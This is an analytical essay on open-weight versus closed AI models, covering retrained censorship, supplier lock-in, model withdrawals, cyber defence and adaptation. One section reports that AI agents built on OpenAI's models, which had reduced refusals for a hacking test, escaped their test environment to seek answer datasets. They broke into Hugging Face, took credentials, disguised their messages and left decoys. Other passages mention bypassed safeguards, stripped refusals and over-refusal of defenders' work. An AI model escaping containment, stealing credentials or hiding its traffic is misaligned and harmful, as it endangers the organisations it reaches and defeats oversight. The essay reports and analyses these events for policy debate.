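*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) sensibly concludes from the R1 case that censorship can be removed from a model, but there is no neutral model underneath, so removing it means training in something else. Perplexity, an American company, replaced defaults that suited the Chinese government with defaults of its own choosing. It named the model after the year of American independence and has not disclosed where the replacement answers came from. The new defaults are probably far more accurate on Tiananmen Square, but users have to test their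 neutrality or take Perplexity's word for it. Anyone who disagrees with Perplexity's choices can retrain the model again, which is what supporters of open weights want.

### Safeguards, defaults and inherited values

The most serious objection is that people who can train away a model's censorship can also train away its safeguards. Thinking Machines hopes developers can avoid this conflict by keeping specialised dangerous knowledge out of a model, so that changing its values would give users little they could misuse, but it describes this as an open research question.

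One group can revise a model for everyone else, which is one response to the objection that a freedom few people use changes little. Most people will never fine-tune a model, and if Voss is right, neither will most engineers, but they can use a version someone else has revised. Perplexity's page for R1 1776 on Hugging Face shows 57,030 downloads in a month, and Perplexity also offered the model through an API. People still have to know that a revised version exists and why they might want it, and someone who never asks about Taiwan has little reason to look for one.

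Derived models also come from very few base models, lately mostly Alibaba's Qwen, so one Chinese company's choices carry over to most of what outsiders build unless someone notices and changes them. Those choices have become harder to notice as the training data behind popular models has become less available. Longpre and colleagues found that models with available training data received 79.3% of downloads in 2022 but only 39% in 2025. The usual reply is that the closed market is just as concentrated, and that the maker of a derived model can at least correct what it inherits, but the maker can only correct problems it knows about. The maker of a medical chatbot based on Qwen might never test it on politics, and would then pass on Alibaba's political defaults without having chosen them.

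Open weights give control to whoever runs the model, which is often an employer, a school or a government rather than the user asking the questions. A government that dislikes Llama's answers can retrain it to follow the official line and install it in every classroom. With a closed model, it would first have to persuade the developer. Students with their own computers could still run a different version if they can download it.

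## Surveys and case reports on dependence on a supplier

Besides setting a closed model's values, its developer can raise the price, change the terms, alter the model or withdraw it, and a government can order the developer to do so. Supporters of open weights say that customers want protection from this dependence and that a downloaded copy provides it. Several surveys have asked users what they want, and since 2025 some customers have lost access to a model they were using.

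### What users say they want

The most detailed account is *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026), a study of r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines. The researchers collected 52,518 posts from March 2023 to January 2025, sorted them by topic with software, and closely read 134 of the most discussed.

Reliability was a common motive. One member's work had broken after an unannounced API update, and another got very different answers when sending the same prompt to the same API (though local models' answers also vary if the user leaves random sampling on). A member who used models in therapy needed to protect patients' privacy. Others wanted fewer refusals, for horror stories or erotic role-play, or liked experimenting without paying for each request. One calculated that processing 8 billion tokens at home cost $20 in electricity, compared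 with $400 through the cheapest API. Another estimated that an Apple computer would have to run at full capacity for six years to pay for itself against OpenAI's prices. The two estimates are compatible because the $20 excludes the hardware.

The main deterrents were difficult installation, weaker performance (especially in languages other than English) and the cost of hardware for heavy work.

Most members of this forum had already chosen local models, and people who tried one and gave up probably stopped posting. The study therefore shows which motives exist but not how common they are among AI users. The posts end ten days after DeepSeek released R1, so the complaints about performance are about much older models.

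It is often unclear what the percentages in company surveys measure. Meta commissioned the best-known report, which the Linux Foundation published in May 2025. Its main figures, given in *Open Source AI is Transforming the Economy* (Nagle, 2025), are that 63% of companies use open models and that 89% of organisations that have adopted AI use open-source AI somewhere in their systems. Two thirds of organisations say open-source AI is cheaper to deploy, and nearly half give cost savings as a primary reason for choosing it. The report reviews earlier studies and the foundation's own data, according to *Open Source AI* (Jackson, 2025). TFiR's *How Open Source AI Is Reshaping Economics, Talent, and Innovation* traces the 89% to a Linux Foundation survey on generative AI, but describes it as the share of adopters who said their AI "stack" was open source.

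Those claims differ because, under Nagle's wording, a company that sends every prompt to GPT through an open-source library might count as using open-source AI. This would help explain how 89% of adopters could use open-source AI when open-weight models earned only about 4% of the revenue on OpenRouter in 2025. Meta's website nevertheless presented the report as showing how models "like Llama" drive growth, according to IT Pro's *Meta faces new ‘open washing’ accusations with AI whitepaper*.

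The 2026 State of Open Source survey asked directly about dependence. In it, 62% of respondents gave cost as a reason for using open-source software and 55% gave avoiding lock-in to a vendor, according to ADMIN Magazine's *Avoiding Vendor Lock-in Surges as a Top Reason for Using Open Source*. The lock-in figure had risen by 68% in a year, which implies it was about 33% the year before. But the more than 700 respondents used open-source software in general, according to Open Source Initiative's *The 2026 State of Open Source Report*, so many may have been thinking of databases rather than AI models. Perforce, which ran the survey, sells support for open-source software.

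IT Pro's *Open source AI models are cheaper than closed source competitors* cites a survey by IBM and Morning Consult in which 51% of companies using open-source AI tools reported a positive return, compared with 41% of those not using them. Companies with skilled engineers are more likely both to use open tools and to succeed with AI, so the difference may have little to do with openness.

### How customers become locked in

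Customers are locked in when leaving a supplier would cost so much that they stay even if a rival offers a better deal. With AI models, most of this cost comes from what the customer has built around the model. A company writes prompts that suit one model, tests that check its answers, and programs that use the developer's own tools. A rival model may be just as capable but format dates differently or follow an instruction incorrectly, so the company has to test everything again.

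Suppose switching suppliers would cost an insurer $120,000, and the insurer plans two years ahead. Its current supplier can charge up to $60,000 a year more than an equally good rival before switching would save the insurer money. The supplier can also use this advantage without raising its price, for instance by tightening usage limits.

With open weights, the insurer avoids most of this cost when it changes hosts, because it can keep the same model and its prompts and tests still work. But moving from Kimi to Qwen could take as much retesting as moving from GPT to Claude.

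Companies seem to underestimate how hard it is to change AI suppliers. 商傳媒's *企業換AI供應商落差大 僅四成順利轉移引發綁架警訊* (2026) reports on a survey of 500 US executives by Zapier, which sells automation software. 89% of the executives expected to be able to change suppliers within a month, but only 42% of the companies that had tried said it went smoothly. The gap is less striking than it looks, because a difficult move can still take less than a month.

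IBM (2026) also surveyed 1,000 executives worldwide about dependence on AI suppliers, as reported in CBINEWS's *IBM 研究：控制力走低、依赖度上行* (2026). Of these, 71% said it would be hard to replace their main AI supplier or model, and 81% said that losing a supplier for seven days would do severe or catastrophic damage. Their companies had suffered an average of six AI-related disruptions in two years, mostly because of problems with a supplier's service. But 91% said they didn't fully understand which suppliers, models and infrastructure they depended on, so their answers about a seven-day outage are partly guesses. IBM sells open models and consulting to companies with these worries.

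Even customers who want to stay with a supplier have to retest when it retires a model. Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, November 30 to December 11* (2026) lists deadlines for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and o3 within twelve days. The models were roughly 14 to 20 months old. For the insurer, considering a rival takes the least extra work when a model is retired, because it has to test the supplier's replacement anyway.

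### Customers who lost a model

Retirement usually comes with a published date. The table lists less routine cases in which customers lost access or faced losing it.

| Access lost | Date | Notice | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, first removal | 7 August 2025 | None | OpenAI |
| Claude, for majority-Chinese-owned companies abroad | 5 September 2025 | None | Anthropic |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, final removal | 13 February 2026 | 15 days | OpenAI |
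| Claude, for US federal agencies | From 27 February 2026 | Up to six months to phase it out | US government |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for everyone | 12 June 2026 | None | US government, then Anthropic |
| OpenAI's models in Cursor | 12 November 2026 (planned) | About 11 weeks | OpenAI |

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. Some users had built routines around the old model, and others were attached to its warm manner. After they protested, OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised plenty of notice before any later removal. When OpenAI removed it again, it gave 15 days' notice. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but with over 800 million people using ChatGPT, that could be hundreds of thousands of people.

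By then OpenAI also faced lawsuits from families who said GPT-4o had encouraged suicides or delusions. If the weights had been public, the model's admirers could have kept using it, but OpenAI could not have withdrawn it from people it was harming. Some of what users lose in such cases isn't in the weights. NL Times' *AI model retirement, trade bans expose fragility of centralized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes professionals losing months of "tailored context", which is largely saved instructions and conversations that a closed service could let them export.

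Anthropic's rule of September 2025 covered companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in China or other countries it doesn't serve. A subsidiary in Singapore could therefore lose access to Claude because of its parent company. Anthropic said these companies might have to share data with their governments, or might use Claude to develop competing models. An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the rule would cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, so some of these customers must have relied on Claude heavily. Z.ai offered affected customers free tokens to move to its models. Open weights have an advantage for these customers, because a developer has no practical way to check who owns a company that downloads a file.

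The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude without restrictions, while Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use it for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) recounts that when they couldn't agree, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. President Trump also told federal agencies to stop using its products. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the appeals judges who upheld the designation in September accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

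For the Pentagon, this is a strong argument for open weights, since it could run a downloaded model on its own machines and train away any refusals. Anthropic would see that freedom as the problem. But having the weights would not have helped the civil servants who had to stop using Claude because their own government told them to.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The most sudden withdrawal of 2026 began at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), an export-control order barred the company from giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

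Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to report malicious activity to the government and help develop standards for future models, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026).

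Axios reports that developers' automated work stopped mid-task and companies rushed to switch to rivals, including cheaper Chinese models. But Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few companies could have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's other models kept working. The disruption would have been much worse if customers had been using the model for a year.

The restored model was also more restrictive. A new filter passed suspicious requests to the older Opus 4.8, and Anthropic acknowledged that the filter also stopped a larger number of harmless requests during routine coding. Before the order, Microsoft had already stopped offering Fable 5 to its staff, though it continued to sell the model to customers. Anthropic required customer data to be kept for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse, which conflicted with Microsoft's own rule against retention, according to InfoQ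 (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had also limited Fable 5's help with some AI research without telling users, then backed down after complaints.

A customer's access to a model can depend as much on who owns the customer as on the supplier's terms. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* that Cursor, a coding tool that offers several developers' models, was due to lose OpenAI's models because of its acquisition by SpaceXAI. In June 2025 Windsurf, a similar tool, said that Anthropic had given it less than five days' notice of a sharp cut in access, amid reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf.

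### What a downloaded copy protects against

The order would not have affected a company that was running an open-weight model on its own servers on 12 June. Its model would have been weaker than Fable 5, but neither the model's developer nor a government could have switched it off remotely.

Interest in such models rose after the outage. 李 (2026), in *Anthropic Fable 5 的72小时后禁封，彻底引爆了开源AI？*, quotes Yash Patel, chief executive of Applied Compute, as saying that he had heard more from companies about owning their models in the past month than in the previous year. Applied Compute trains models for companies, so Patel benefits from this interest, and talking about it in the week of an outage doesn't commit a company to anything. Fortune (2026) also found more American companies discussing open models, but noted that the best ones were Chinese. Using them could harm a company's reputation, and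 the US government might forbid it. A company would have to obey such a ban even if it held the weights itself.

Downloaded weights also become outdated. This hardly matters for a company that uses a model to sort invoices, because a model that did the job last year can still do it, but a company that sells a coding assistant would soon lose customers to rivals with newer models. Both depend on the developer for the next version, and the developer may keep it closed, as Meta did with its best models, or add royalties, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. The old version normally keeps its old licence, so the customer has time to find a replacement.

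Running the model takes staff as well as hardware. In a survey by the Linux Foundation (2026), which also sells training, over half of respondents reported gaps in their ability to secure, operate and monitor AI. Updates can also cause problems for people who run models locally. Lee and colleagues found members of r/LocalLLaMA complaining that new versions of the software for running models no longer worked with older model files. They could keep the old software, but then they would miss new security fixes.

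A company without its own hardware can rent machines, but it then depends on a cloud provider. Most companies doubt that they could leave their main provider quickly (Hale, 2026, *Most companies don't think they could leave their main cloud provider quickly*). An open-weight model makes leaving easier, but the company still has to move its data and everything else it runs there.

### Contracts, old weights and second suppliers

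A contract with a long notice period helps customers prepare for a model's planned retirement, but no notice period would have kept Fable 5 running on 12 June. Anthropic's standard policy is to give at least 60 days' notice, which may be enough for a start-up but not for a hospital that has to validate every change. Experts cited by 商傳媒 advise customers to negotiate the notice period, the return of their data and the handover of work before they start, and to practise leaving the supplier.

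Developers can also promise to keep old models. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists, partly out of concern for the models' welfare. Anthropic could then restore a retired model, but the promise gives customers no right to use it. Anthropic has kept one retired model, Claude Opus 3, available to paying users. A stronger promise would be to publish a model's weights when it is retired, as xAI did with Grok 2.5 in August 2025. Most retired models would be of little use to attackers, but a model can have other faults that make its developer reluctant to publish it, as GPT-4o did.

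Using several suppliers protects against more kinds of loss, provided that each can take over the others' work. In IBM's survey, 73% of executives said they intended to use several. But CBINEWS reports that companies mostly ended up with more than one because business units chose separately (69%) or because of where they operated (69%). If the legal department uses Claude and the sales department uses GPT, neither has a backup until someone tests its prompts on the other model. Relying on two American developers also leaves a company exposed to the decisions of a single government.

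An open-weight model is a good backup, even for a company that prefers a closed one. The company can store the weights on an ordinary hard drive, rent a server every few months to check that its prompts still work, and pay for full use only in an emergency. The model only has to be good enough to do the essential work for a few weeks.

The weak point is relying on rented servers. If a large closed developer went offline for a month, thousands of companies would try to rent chips in the same week. Moonshot ran out of capacity just from unveiling a popular model. A company that can't tolerate an outage would have to buy or reserve hardware in advance and pay for it while it sits idle.

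## Cyber defenders' experience with open-weight and closed models

A customer can also lose a model's help while the service is running normally, because the model refuses the request. Security staff run into this more than most users because their work involves the same code and questions as an attack, and nothing in the text of a request proves who sent it.

Supporters of open weights argue that attackers will have capable models whatever the rules say, so if only a few rich organisations have equally good tools for defence, everyone else will be outmatched. On this view, open-weight models give any security team comparable tools, which it can train on its own data and run inside its own network. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) made this argument in April, after Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. Three months later, Hugging Face had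 to defend itself against AI agents, and its staff learned how far the argument held for them.

### What Hugging Face's investigators needed

The agents were inside part of the company's internal systems for about four days, until 13 July 2026. They took credentials and accessed five datasets containing answers to hacking tests. The company found no tampering with its public models and datasets. Its monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, flagged the break-in, and its security team cut off the agents' network access.

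The staff also had to work out, from a log of more than 17,000 events, which credentials the attacking agents had touched, what damage was real and which traces were decoys. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) estimates that this work would normally take days, and says that AI agents did it in hours.

Hugging Face's defenders tried closed frontier models first, presumably because they expected them to do better, even though the company is the main distributor of open-weight models. But the analysis required submitting large quantities of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked those requests. The company's disclosure doesn't name the models or count the refusals. According to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), a later Hugging Face report identified the models as Anthropic's Opus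 and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* adds that the safeguards treated taking an attack program apart the same way as launching one.

The staff switched to a compressed version of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which they ran on their own machines. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) confirms that they used this model in the investigation. According to noze, it worked out how the agents had disguised their messages, decoded the programs hidden in them and built a tool for browsing the log. A plain search of the logs had turned up only a quarter of the secrets that the staff found once they could read the disguised traffic.

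Hugging Face credits GLM-5.2 with the forensic work, but not with detecting or removing the agents. The forensic work also had limits. Rob T. Lee, writing for the security training company SANS, says the team rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because it couldn't tell scattered pieces of test code from real malware.

Running the model locally also kept the attack data, and the credentials in it, inside the company. A closed API would not have done this, even if it had no safeguards.

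The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's closed models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype. Hugging Face didn't know this when it published its first account, which suggested either a closed model that someone had tricked or an open-weight model without restrictions. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability and had deliberately reduced their refusals. OpenAI's technical report says the agents got out of the test environment through a previously unknown flaw in other software. They were looking for the answers to the test.

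Willison (2026) calls this the strongest case yet that unequal access to models hurts software security. It strongly supports one part of the argument, since the defenders had a more restricted tool than the attacker. But it is weak evidence of how often that happens with criminals, who don't have a frontier developer's unreleased models. Hugging Face, which Nvidia has since agreed to buy, also has an interest in this lesson because its business is built on open models. It concedes, however, that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

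### How often legitimate work gets blocked

Anthropic had said openly that its filter would make this kind of mistake. Cyber Management Alliance's *When AI Attacks and Defends* reports that Anthropic explained on 30 June that a request "has to look very clearly safe to avoid triggering the classifier". A filter like this scores each request for how dangerous it looks and blocks everything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more requests from both attackers and defenders. A request that contains working malware will score high whoever sends it, so incident responders are blocked more often than a company's average programmer.

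Even a low refusal rate can cause most runs of an automated task to fail. Suppose an investigator's agent needs to make 20 requests in a row, each building on the last answer, and the filter has an independent 5% chance of blocking each one. The agent will finish about 36% of its runs (0.95²⁰). With a 1% chance, it would finish about 82%.

Other defenders describe similar trouble. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* (2026) describes how its writer, who works with teams that test an organisation by attacking it, ran into Anthropic's new restrictions in April while using Claude Code. The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* reports that the newsletter's own team recently had an experience similar to Hugging Face's. These cases show that refusals happen at bad moments, but not how often legitimate requests are refused.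 Measuring that would take a sample that includes successful requests, which people seldom write about. Anthropic could produce the figure fairly easily by counting how many requests its filter blocks from customers it has already verified as security professionals.

Many users have trained the refusals out of open-weight models. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counts more than 6,500 models on the site in July that were labelled as having their safeguards removed. George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, complained that this makes near-frontier capability available to anyone "regardless of intent". The number of uploads is a poor measure of the danger, because one capable model matters more than thousands of small ones. Still, if defenders can freely download a model that never refuses, attackers can too.

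### Finding flaws and fixing them

Decoding a log is easier than finding a new flaw in a program, so GLM-5.2's success at decoding doesn't establish that open-weight models are good enough at finding flaws. The test results are fairly encouraging, although open-weight models have been several months behind closed models on cyber tasks generally. GLM-5.3 matched Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but not at building working attacks. This suits defenders because someone who maintains a program mainly needs to know where the flaw is, though a working attack helps prove that a reported flaw is real.

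About half of AI-written patches fail, which suggests that models are worse at fixing flaws than at finding them. If a model finds flaws faster than anyone can fix them, maintainers have a longer list of flaws to fix, and attackers can use the same model to find those flaws too.

In an April essay, Hugging Face argues that the model matters less than the system around it, and that small models in a system built by security experts could match Mythos's results more cheaply, but the essay doesn't test this. If Hugging Face is right, attackers with expertise can build such systems too, and organisations without any expertise gain little.

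Safety measures on open-weight models can also hinder defenders. Developers can't filter requests to a model that people run on their own machines, so those worried about misuse have to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. An investigator who downloads Kimi gets the same weaker version as everyone else and can't apply for the stronger one.

### Why equal tools may not give equal results

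Amodei doubts that equal access leads to better defence. On Anthropic's website, he asks developers to settle the question by "rigorous pre-release testing". Software is a more favourable case for openness than his example of biology, because a vendor can write a fix in a day and send it to millions of machines, though they may not receive it in time.

Hugging Face describes security as a race through four stages: detecting a flaw, verifying it, coordinating a response and installing the patch on people's systems. AI speeds up the first two for both sides. Only the defender has to do the last one, and it is slow for reasons that a better model doesn't remove. Suppose a vendor publishes a fix and attackers need 30 days to work out from it how to break into unpatched systems. A hospital that installs the fix after 20 days is safe. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the hospital is exposed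 for 19 days, even if AI also helped the vendor write the fix. An AI agent could test the update for the hospital, but someone still has to schedule an hour when the scanners can be offline.

Hugging Face notes in the same essay that most old code inside devices is closed and no longer maintained, and that AI is getting better at analysing such code without the source. It argues from this that secrecy no longer gives much protection. But unmaintained code also weakens the claim that wide access favours defenders, because some systems never get a fix. When a model finds a flaw in a router whose maker has gone out of business, attackers can exploit it, and the owner's only defence is to throw the router away.

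Attackers also need only one way in. If a company has 50 serious flaws and a 95% chance of finding and fixing each one, its chance of fixing them all is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If the chance for each flaw is 99%, it is 61%. A better model improves the company's odds, but it also makes an attacker more likely to find any flaws that remain. Most of the agents' 17,600 actions against Hugging Face failed, but that hardly mattered, because an agent can try again almost immediately.

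The rule that an attacker needs only one weakness applies mostly to getting in. An intruder who is already inside has to take many further steps without being noticed, and thousands of failed attempts leave traces. Hugging Face's systems picked up several of them. Nobody connected them quickly enough, as noze explains, because the alerts weren't given enough priority and much of the attack took place over a weekend. The agents also got much further because a shared credential had far more access than it should have. Hugging Face has since set up its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day. This change probably does more for its security than the choice of model for the investigation, and it didn't depend on open weights.

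So an open release should help defenders most where updates install themselves and someone watches the alerts. It is more likely to help attackers where old equipment stays in use for years. It also matters what each side could already do. A bank that already uses Mythos 5 gains almost nothing from a weaker open-weight model, whereas a criminal who had no good model gains a lot. The defenders who gain as much as the criminal are the ones closed developers haven't let in. (Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3 argues that this particular release went badly for defenders.)

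### Organisations without a security team

Hugging Face had its own chips and people who knew how to run a large model on them. In a comment under the disclosure, one reader asked whether a small company without that hardware could do anything useful with a 27-billion-weight Qwen model. Another replied that GLM-5.2 runs on four of Nvidia's small desktop AI computers. These cost about $4,000 each when they went on sale in 2025, so a medium-sized company could afford them. Nobody in the exchange said they had investigated an attack that way.

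Having the hardware to run a model wouldn't help a dentist's office or a village school, which has no one to read an alert, may keep no useful logs, and wouldn't know what to ask the model. Its security depends on automatic updates and on the company that manages its computers. An open-weight model can help indirectly if that company uses it to monitor hundreds of small customers at a price they can afford, and so can a closed model that the company has permission to use.

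The direct benefit therefore goes mainly to organisations that have skilled staff but no special arrangement with a frontier developer. Hugging Face was in roughly that position in July.

### Vetted access to closed models

Closed developers could meet much of the need by verifying who defenders are and relaxing safeguards for them. This is technically possible, since government evaluators already get versions of closed models with some safeguards switched off. Anthropic has two such arrangements. Malwarebytes' *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 “abruptly disabled” after US gov. ban* says that in June only government agencies and selected corporate partners were using Mythos 5, the version without the public model's restrictions. Security professionals outside that group can apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which Anthropic introduced with Opus 4.7 in April.

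Diana Kelley, the security chief of Noma Security, says in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* that no frontier provider offers incident responders a verified way round the safeguards. That is too strong as a general claim, given Anthropic's programme, but it is closer to the truth for someone in the middle of an attack who hasn't already applied.

| Way of getting a model | Who can use it | What could go wrong during an attack |
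|---|---|---|
| Ordinary closed API | Any customer | Safeguards block the attack data |
| Verified access to a closed model | Professionals whom the developer approves | Approval comes too late, or a government suspends the model |
| Mythos 5 | Government agencies and selected companies | The organisation isn't on the list, or a government suspends the model |
| Open-weight model on the defender's machines | Anyone with the hardware and skilled staff | Nobody has set it up or tested it, or it isn't good enough |

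Approval must be fast to help in an emergency. The agents were active for four and a half days in total, so a developer that took a week to check an application would have answered after they had gone. Lee, who helped write a post-mortem of the incident for security chiefs, says, "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." The post-mortem advises companies to test an open-weight model with cyber skills before they need one. A company could also complete verification in advance, which would remove most of the delay for staff who know they'll need it. A company that hasn't thought about forensics before a break-in will have neither verification nor an open-weight model ready.

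When a developer chooses who gets access to a model, it tends to favour organisations it already knows. It may find it hard to verify a volunteer who maintains a widely used library, a freelance researcher, or a hospital in a country where it has no staff. If it loosens its checks to include them, some attackers will get access by posing as defenders. Open weights avoid the verification problem by giving everyone access, including attackers.

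A government can also cut off users the developer has approved. The June export-control order covered Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5, so agencies and companies that were using Mythos 5 to secure their systems lost access to it. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the Trump administration to reverse the order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who organised the letter, said the government had set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research". The attack on Hugging Face began eight days after Fable 5 became available again.

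Few defenders have to choose between open-weight and closed models. DeGrazia, in *When Frontier Models Say No*, recommends local models for private data, large volumes of logs and work that commercial services block, and commercial models where they work better. Her advice not to rely on local models alone is somewhat more credible because she teaches a course on them.

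## How rising capability changes the case

One argument for publishing weights is that it lets companies, regulators and the public get used to AI gradually. They learn from models whose misuse they can handle, and so have better defences and laws when stronger models arrive. A long period of secrecy followed by a sudden release would leave them unprepared, because people can prepare only for abilities they know about.

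### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner explains more precisely how preparation could work. She calls the time lag between frontier models and widely available ones an adaptation buffer. During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do because a closed model can already do it. She suggests using this time, for example, to teach the operators of critical infrastructure about AI-driven attacks, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. Many of these measures don't involve AI.

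Toner thinks it is a mistake to try to permanently prevent dangerous models from spreading, because any given level of capability quickly becomes cheaper to reach. A government can track the few enormous computing clusters that train frontier models. But it would have to watch more and more people as the cost fell if it wanted to stop anyone from having a model that could help a novice attack a power grid. She compares this to a world in which a bomb needed less and less uranium, until anyone with a large enough plot of land came under scrutiny. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* adds that even nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and some military confrontation, and that they could be enforced only because weapons depend on enriched uranium.

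The buffer can be shorter than the time defenders need. Suppose a water company needs 18 months to replace vulnerable equipment, and open-weight models match closed ones at hacking after six months, which is within the range AISI estimated in July. If the company starts when the closed model appears, attackers will have a year to use the open one before the work is finished. To finish in time, the company would have to start a year before the closed model appeared, relying on a forecast. Toner therefore wants better forecasts as well as limited delays to open release. She warns that the buffer may still be too short if AI advances very fast. She is also less hopeful that adaptation would help against models that escape human control, since society has no experience with that problem.

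Toner accepts that dangerous capabilities will spread, which may appeal to supporters of openness. But the buffer exists only because open-weight models lag, and Toner calls that lag valuable. If a developer released the weights of the world's most capable model on the day it finished training, people would have only as much time to prepare as they had gained by anticipating the model.

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) describe ways to prepare. They trace a harm through five steps: a developer builds a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Keeping weights closed acts on the second step, while adaptation acts on the last three. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to an arms manufacturer's staff, hoping to get into its files. The company can make staff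 contact details harder to find, give fewer employees access to sensitive files, and plant false documents so that a thief can't trust what they steal.

Bernardi and colleagues also expect restrictions on the models themselves to become less effective. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth as much. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 required. Adaptation makes openness safer because a well-prepared society can tolerate stronger public models. However, a developer such as Z.ai can choose when to release a model without paying for the preparation, such as the patches that hospitals have to install.

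### Evidence that exposure helps

There is little direct evidence that exposure to open weights makes society better prepared. Bernardi and colleagues offer historical analogies, such as the fall in pedestrian collisions in Britain. Pedestrians became more careful, but speed limits and safety campaigns also contributed. People also had decades to adapt to cars, while AI models gain new abilities every few months.

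Image generators are a closer case. People have used open-weight models to make sexual images of children, and of real people without their consent. The US Take It Down Act requires websites to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. It became law in May 2025, nearly three years after Stable Diffusion's release, and by then many people had become victims. Exposure may have contributed to the law, although the sharing of real photographs was already reason enough for one.

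In cybersecurity, Fasano and colleagues argue that Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start, during which they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. This is evidence that defenders will use a head start, but Anthropic created this one by keeping the model from the public. The head start was also more useful for finding flaws than for fixing them, since most of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers were still unpatched in late May.

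Closed models that the public can use provide much of the same exposure. Far more teachers, employers and judges have learned what AI can do from ChatGPT than from any downloadable model, and OpenAI can change ChatGPT if something goes wrong. Open weights also let people experience models without filters or monitoring, which are the kind attackers will have. Government testers can get some of that experience from closed models with safeguards switched off, but a bank or a freelance researcher usually can't. Gradual exposure is therefore a good argument for letting the public use new models early, but a weaker one for publishing their weights.

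In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, and warn against treating this as evidence of safety. The lack of such misuse is some evidence that the models of the time were not very dangerous, but hardly any evidence about models with abilities they lacked.

### How each argument changes

| Argument for open weights | As models get stronger | Main reason |
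|---|---|---|
| Price and competition | Grows | Buyers spend more on AI, so weak competition costs them more |
| Innovation | Could go either way | People can build more on a better model, but fewer can afford to fine-tune it |
| Science | Grows for research on new abilities | Only the largest models have these abilities, though few laboratories can run them |
| Outside scrutiny | Grows | An undetected fault does more damage |
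| Privacy | Changes little | The user needs a model that is good enough and fits on a private machine |
| Adaptation to a skill or language | Shrinks | General models handle more of these tasks without further training |
| Control over a model's values | Grows | Models influence more decisions |
| Independence | Grows | Customers hand over more work, so losing a model costs more |
| Cyber defence | Could go either way | Attackers get the same improvement |
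| Spread of power | Grows | Whoever controls a stronger model can do more with it |

For many uses, further improvements in a model eventually stop mattering. If a clinic's local model already summarises notes reliably, the clinic gains almost nothing when someone publishes a model that can also prove theorems. So even if supporters are right that open models are enormously valuable in total, that doesn't show that publishing the next one would add much.

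The next open model may still help people who can't run it, because others can distil it into smaller models, as DeepSeek did with R1. R1's licence allows this kind of distillation, which developers of closed models restrict.

The cost of hardware also limits misuse. Tse and colleagues expect the misuse of frontier open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced attackers, because running and fine-tuning the largest ones takes a lot of computing power and expertise. But smaller models can be dangerous too. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, about a ninth as many as Kimi K3. At 4 bits per weight, it would need roughly 160 GB of memory, which an attacker can rent by the hour.

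### An example of when the answer flips

Suppose a developer has to choose between publishing a model's weights and offering the model only as a closed service. Let *B* be how much more society gains from publication than from the closed service, *p* the probability that publication causes a catastrophe, and *L* the damage from that catastrophe. The probability is net of any attacks that defenders use the model to prevent. Publishing is worthwhile if *B* is greater than *pL*.

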